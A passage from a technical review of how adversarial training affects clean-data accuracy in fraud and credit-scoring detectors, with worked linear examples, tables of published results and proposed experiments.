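| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The same increase in 1/λ lowers clean accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point on digits and almost ten points on photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify. Fraud detectors could likewise lose less accuracy when their data are easier to classify.

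*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the second term of the TRADES loss pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the model misclassifies the clean example. This weakness matters for fraud detection. If a fraud scores 0.2 with and without an attack, the second term is at its minimum, although the detector misses the fraud both times. The loss that Guo and colleagues use at TaoBao compares the attacked copy's score with the true label, so training keeps pushing the score up.

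The second term in TRADES also covers benign transactions, which fraudsters have no reason to disguise as fraud. At one fraud per 30 benign transactions, about 97% of the examples in that term would be benign. Operators should probably restrict that term to frauds.

### The reply that data or training is to blame

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows that adversarial training can reduce clean performance even when a perfect and perfectly robust model exists. Its simplest example is a linear model with three features. The training data determines the third weight but contains no information about the first two, whose true values are, say, 1 and 0. Among all the models that fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest weights, so it sets both to 0.

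Training now adds a correctly labeled perturbed example that raises the first two features by one each. Its label implies that the two weights add up to 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the model's clean error rises. Enough data would determine both weights and remove the problem.

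On CIFAR-10, the clean loss from adversarial training did shrink as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested robust self-training, which uses extra data without labels. An ordinary model first guesses the labels of the extra examples, and a new model then goes through adversarial training on both sets. For linear regression without noise, they prove that this never increases clean error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* found that it removes most of the loss in a simple curve-fitting problem. With 500,000 extra photographs, the CIFAR-10 results were:

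| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra photographs | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra data improves both columns for adversarial training. It also helps ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between the two methods when both use the extra data, which is 96.4% for ordinary training and 91.8% for adversarial training. This amount of data reduces the gap from 7.9 points to 4.6, so more than half of it remains.

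Tsipras and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially of digits, and reduced it when there were many. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two findings. In this theory, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then disappears if the attacks are weak, but it never disappears if they are strong enough to change the correct answer.

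TaoBao's attacks seem closer to the strong kind. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that a perturbation leaves the probability of each label unchanged, as slightly changing a photograph's brightness does. Based on browsing history alone, however, a purchase from a blank TaoBao account has a 36% chance of being fraudulent, and adding a single record moves it into a group where the chance is about 1%.

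*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) responds directly to Tsipras and colleagues, concluding that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". It argues that images of different classes are rarely close to each other in standard datasets, so a classifier could place its boundary in the gap, out of reach of small perturbations. It attributes the trade-off to current training methods, which fail to find such a boundary. This argument is less convincing for fraud, because TaoBao's original detector confuses some frauds with honest purchases even without an attack.

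These theories also explain little about rare classes. Tsipras and colleagues assume equally common classes, and Raghunathan and colleagues prove their results for regression. Zhang and colleagues' decomposition holds at any class ratio, but it counts all errors equally, so overall error hardly changes when a detector misses more of a rare kind of fraud.

### What the attacker can do to a linear score

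A linear detector shows what information a model has to give up when it is hardened. The linear detector's fraud score is w·x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and a higher score is more suspicious. We assume that, as at TaoBao, the attacker can only increase the manipulable features. Adding δᵢ to feature i changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker gains only by increasing features with negative weights, which make a transaction look more benign as they rise.

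Under an L1 budget of q, the best attack spends everything on the feature with the most negative weight. Under an L2 budget, it spreads the change over all the negative weights in proportion to their size. The score falls by

- L1: q · max |wᵢ|
- L2: q · √(Σ wᵢ²)

where both formulas cover only the negative weights on manipulable features. If these are −0.3 and −0.4, an L1 budget of 30 lowers the score by 30 × 0.4 = 12, and an L2 budget of 6 lowers it by 6 × 0.5 = 3. Restricting the attacker to whole records reduces the L2 figure slightly, to 2.9.

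Adversarial training subtracts this amount from every attacked fraud's score before computing the loss. This directly penalizes negative weights on manipulable features, but not positive weights on those features or any weights on fixed features. Keeping the positive weights could help at TaoBao because an attacker who cannot remove records cannot hide an unusually long browsing history. Among buyers there with any browsing history, very long histories are about twice as common for frauds as for benign transactions.

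The L∞ attack in Tsipras and colleagues' proof is harsher. It lowers the score by its budget, ε, times the sum of the absolute weights. Many small weights can therefore allow as large a drop as a few large ones, so adversarial training sets the weights of the weak features to zero. In an experiment that separated handwritten fives from sevens, the adversarially trained linear classifier gave no weight to weakly informative pixels, while the standard one used them.

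An L1 attacker can exploit only the most negative weight, so a detector can still use benign evidence spread over many features. Suppose every category has a weight of −0.1. An attacker with 30 records lowers the score by 3, but an honest shopper with 208 records, the average for benign buyers with any history, lowers it by 20.8. Browsing history therefore still helps the detector separate the two.

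TaoBao's logarithm removes much of this advantage. If the shopper's 208 records are spread evenly over ten categories, the logarithms add up to 30.8. The attacker reaches 20.8 by adding one record to each of 30 empty categories. A neural network can combine the counts in other ways, but this calculation suggests that the network cannot simply treat a broad history as evidence of honesty.

### An example with two features

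Suppose a detector uses two features. The first averages 1.5 for frauds and −1.5 for benign transactions, and the second averages 0.5 and −0.5. Within each class, the features vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The fraudster cannot change the first feature but can lower the second by up to 3.

Without an attack, the best detector weights the two features 3 to 1. ROC AUC is Φ(D/√2), where D is the difference between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this detector, D = √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 and ROC AUC is 0.987.

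Under attack, the manipulable feature becomes harmful because lowering it by 3 changes the difference between the classes from +1 to −2. Reversing its weight would not help, because the fraudster could then leave the feature unchanged. The most robust linear detector ignores the feature, which gives D = 3 and a ROC AUC of 0.983, with or without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers the clean-data AUC by only 0.004.

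If we swap the means so that the fixed feature is the weak one, the original detector's clean ROC AUC is still 0.987. But the hardened detector has only the weak feature left, so D = 1 and its ROC AUC falls to 0.760.

Real features are rarely independent, so the table adds a third case where both features are strong (a difference of 3 each) and have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The attack always lowers the manipulable feature by 3.

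| Case | Clean, original | Clean, hardened | Attacked, original | Attacked, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fixed, weak manipulable | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Weak fixed, strong manipulable | 0.987 | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| Both strong, closely correlated | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.862 | 0.983 |

In the third case, the manipulable feature is very informative by itself but adds little to the fixed one. The original detector nevertheless gives both features equal weight. An attacker who could lower the manipulable feature by 6 would reduce the detector to random guessing, yet hardening would lower clean-data performance by only 0.002. A damaging attack therefore doesn't imply a large loss from hardening, because a detector can rely heavily on a feature it could do almost as well without.

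### How well the explanation fits the fraud studies

TaoBao has the same pattern as the third case, since attacks badly weakened the original detector but hardening barely reduced its performance on clean data. The browsing counts are useful, because a blank history is a strong sign of fraud. If the hardened detector largely ignores the counts, the fixed features must identify most of the same frauds. That is plausible, because TaoBao's experts say that frauds from blank accounts are easier to detect, and the suspicion scores may identify many of these frauds.

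Alternatively, the hardened detector may still use the counts, but in ways that an attacker cannot exploit with 30 extra records, perhaps by detecting suspicious combinations of categories. Without results for the fixed features alone, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Changing cards might explain the larger loss in clean-data performance at Feedzai, because it resets the card totals the detector relies on. If so, the loss should jump once the training budget passes 33, the cost of the cheapest card change.

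Any such jump was small in the results of Melo and colleagues. All their hardened models, including those trained with a budget of 30, lost 4 to 7%, so allowing card changes can have added at most about three percentage points. Most of the loss must come from something else, such as perturbed amounts and locations, or a detector whose performance declines faster over time after hardening.

In their discussion of FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues argue that robustness depends on the overlap between the features an attacker can change and the features that predict fraud. Judging by their masked attacks, the overlap is small on IEEE-CIS and large on Lending Club. If overlap also determines how much adversarial training reduces clean-data performance, the reduction should be small on IEEE-CIS and large on Lending Club.

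The available evidence does not support the prediction for Lending Club, since the hardened network's scores under attack show no sign of a large clean loss. Simonetto and colleagues' RLN network, on loans from the same lender, had almost no resistance to attack before hardening, yet hardening barely reduced its clean performance. Both networks apparently used manipulable features that they did not need. A better measure of overlap would therefore count only the information that the fixed features do not already provide.

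### Other reasons the cost can differ

**Budget size.** In the case with a weak fixed feature, the clean cost does not grow steadily with the attacker's budget:

| Largest change to the manipulable feature | Clean ROC AUC after hardening | Attacked, original | Attacked, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.814 | 0.841 |
| 2.5 | 0.943 | 0.712 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.760 |

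Hardening reduces clean-data performance very little until the attacker can move a typical fraud most of the way to a typical benign transaction. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar acceleration in the loss on CIFAR-10. An L2 budget of 20/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 91.8%, while budgets four and sixteen times as large lowered it to 88.4% and 75.8%. TaoBao's small loss at 30 records could therefore be a poor guide to the loss at 100 or 200, if the larger budget lets the attacker alter information that the detector needs.

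**Share of attacked examples.** Training on a mixture of clean and attacked frauds lets the detector keep some weight on a manipulable feature. In the same example, with a maximum change of 3, a detector that gives the strong manipulable feature half as much weight as the fixed one has a ROC AUC of 0.943 on clean data and 0.736 under attack. A detector that ignores the manipulable feature scores 0.760 on both. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each training batch clean, at the largest L2 budget, clean accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.7% and accuracy under attack fell from 39.8% to 34.5%.

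TaoBao's clean performance probably benefits from keeping the original frauds in every batch. Feedzai lost more clean performance, but the share of attacked examples does not easily explain this, because most of its training frauds may have been unmodified even after several rounds.

Adversarial examples also augment the training data, which can stop a model from relying on accidental patterns. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on digits, a small L2 budget raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.41%. Such gains should matter most when data is scarce, so augmentation better explains the occasional improvement on Prosper's small dataset of loans than the near-zero change on TaoBao. But the TaoBao result could still reflect a small gain from augmentation that offsets a small loss of information.

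Of the five networks that Simonetto and colleagues hardened on Lending Club, STG and TabNet lost much more clean-data performance than the other three. All five had access to the same fixed features, so the information in those features cannot explain the difference. The large losses suggest that training failed, which fits Raghunathan and colleagues' reply better than Tsipras and colleagues' proof. Feedzai's trees may have had a milder version of this problem, because Melo and colleagues did not retune the tree algorithm for hardening.

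**Metric.** The most favourable case in the two-feature example looks much less favourable on the measures fraud teams use. The precision figures in the table are based on one fraud per 30 benign transactions.

| Measure | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% | 80% | 75% |
| Precision at a recall of 80% | 72% | 63% |

A loss of 0.004 in ROC AUC corresponds to a 6% relative loss in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Feedzai's 4 to 7% loss in partial AUC might therefore look as small as the losses in credit scoring if Melo and colleagues had reported the full ROC AUC. The choice of metric does not explain TaoBao's result as easily, because average precision is also sensitive to extra false alerts when fraud is rare.

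### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing experiment, already suggested for TaoBao, is to train a detector on only the fixed features, which attacks cannot affect. The most robust detector possible with all the features must do at least as well under attack as this one, and no detector does better under attack than on clean data. The most robust detector must therefore do at least as well on clean data as the fixed-feature detector. If a hardened detector does worse than the fixed-feature detector on clean data, the loss was avoidable, and the operator would have done better to drop the manipulable features.

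At TaoBao, an average precision of about 0.88 for such a detector would suggest that the browsing counts are mostly redundant. A value of 0.7 would show that the hardened detector still gets a lot of information from the counts, despite the attacks. For TabNet on the loan data, a ROC AUC above 0.656 would show that part of the loss was unnecessary.

The remaining explanations call for experiments that change one thing at a time:

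| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Harden on 10%, 30% and 100% of the training data | The clean loss shrinks towards zero as the data grows |
| Budget size | Train Feedzai's detector with budgets just below and above 33 and 49 | The clean loss jumps when a new kind of card change becomes possible |
| Share of attacked examples | Vary γ, the weight of the attacked copies, and leave the rest unchanged | The clean loss grows steadily with γ |
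| Augmentation | Replace the attacked copies with copies that have the same number of randomly placed records | Random copies improve clean performance as well |
| Model class | Harden trees and networks on the same transactions with the same budget | The loss differs although the fixed features are the same |
| Metric | Compute ROC AUC, partial AUC and average precision from the same scores | The ranking of the losses changes with the measure |

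Each comparison needs several training runs and a measurement of performance under attack. Otherwise, a change that only weakens the defence, such as a lower γ, could be mistaken for a way to get the same robustness with less loss of clean-data performance.
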